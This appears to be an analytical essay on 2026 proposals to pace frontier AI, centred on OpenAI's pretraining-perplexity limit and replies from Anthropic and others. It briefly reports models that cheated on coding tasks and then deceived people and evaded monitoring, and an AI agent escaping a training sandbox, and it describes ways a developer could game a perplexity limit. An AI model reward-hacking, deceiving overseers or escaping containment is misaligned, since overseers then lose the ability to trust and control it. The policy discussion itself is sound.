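In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

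Many people welcomed the data even if they doubted the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of the better measures people needed. He quoted a METR staff member who wasn't sure perplexity was right for pacing but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently.

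### Altman and Brockman's call for limits

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

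The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Loosening them because of better safety methods would depend on whether people could still monitor what models did, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

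But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the essay, since a developer could endorse all of it without changing what it does, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still constrain developers.

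This was still a clearer commitment to stopping than OpenAI had made in 2023 or 2025. It also sets a new safety standard for each level of capability, as Carlsmith recommended. However, Altman and Brockman's conditions are about safeguards, and would apply whether AI or people had developed those safeguards.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He said his aim was to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He wrote that loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

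Models learn much of their skill at solving scientific problems and writing code during reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese writer 极客慢生活 (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's reply that compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic maintains. The figures show how much of a model's capability its loss can fail to reflect.

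| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three of Anthropic's own models while their loss hardly changed.

Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is also a safety worry. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model may learn to exploit mistakes in how developers assign rewards. 极客慢生活 recalls that in 2025 Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. If a limit on pretraining made every developer rely more on reinforcement learning, it might slow capability growth but make models harder to align.

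Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and had proposed using other measurements alongside it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight a shared limit should give to perplexity.

The AI Futures Project examined whether the proposal would slow anyone down. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They showed that a company could easily cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to detect subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides text into pieces.

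Larsen and colleagues also expected a buildup of unused training methods, which thieves could pass to other developers during the pause. They wanted to limit research on such methods as well.

They supported the proposal anyway, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and because a standard that people can amend is better than none. But they wanted a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki hadn't specified.

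### Two kinds of trigger

A perplexity limit and a late slowdown would start for different reasons.

| | Limit on measured capability | Late slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts when | A model reaches an agreed score | AI can do alignment research at expert level |
| Main evidence | Perplexity and other standard tests | The quality of the research AI produces |
| Ends when | People can understand and monitor AI well enough | Developers know how to make the next level safe |
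| Likeliest mistake | The score misses gains from later training | People disagree about whether AI is good enough yet |

A perplexity score is much easier to write into an agreement. Two companies that distrust each other can test their models on the same hidden text, whereas they might argue for months about whether an AI's research was as good as an expert's. But perplexity doesn't measure a model's ability to do alignment research. Too strict a limit would stop development while people still have to do most of the alignment research, and if the limit is too loose, AI may already be improving itself when it takes effect.

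Reinforcement learning makes this harder to predict. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that existing pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. That would partly help a late slowdown, because developers could obey a perplexity limit and still train a capable alignment researcher. But they could train a capabilities researcher the same way, and it could probably help build smarter AI despite the limit.

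It may be better to use the two triggers for different purposes. A capability limit can determine when developers have to stop, since rivals can check it, and tests of alignment research can determine how long the stop is likely to be useful. AI 2040 has a similar arrangement, with a shared ceiling that stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Developers would still need a broader measure than perplexity to know when they had reached that level.

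### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI has stopped work on its most capable models at least once since its two-week pause in July. Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of these models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, which many people had doubted. But OpenAI was reacting to an accident, and it hadn't agreed to stop at any particular level of capability.

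Overall, development was getting faster. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast in the same year as the pause. Altman and Brockman called for shared rules partly because they didn't want cautious developers to fall behind.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for pacing. His second essay on the subject set out five principles for AI laws, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of this but objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence itself. Amodei thinks a company at the frontier can get the others to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz thought those practices were still "woefully inadequate", so he didn't think they justified the extra speed.

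A speed limit on self-improvement would be closer to a late slowdown than a limit on perplexity would, because it depends on how much AI contributes to research, which someone would have to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a first set of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It expects the figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down.

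The figures on computing power could matter most for automated alignment research. Cotra had wanted companies to report how much of their AI labour went to safety. A company could satisfy a perplexity limit by no longer training larger models, but move the spare chips to reinforcement learning instead of alignment research. Regular figures on how companies used their chips would let outsiders see whether this was happening.
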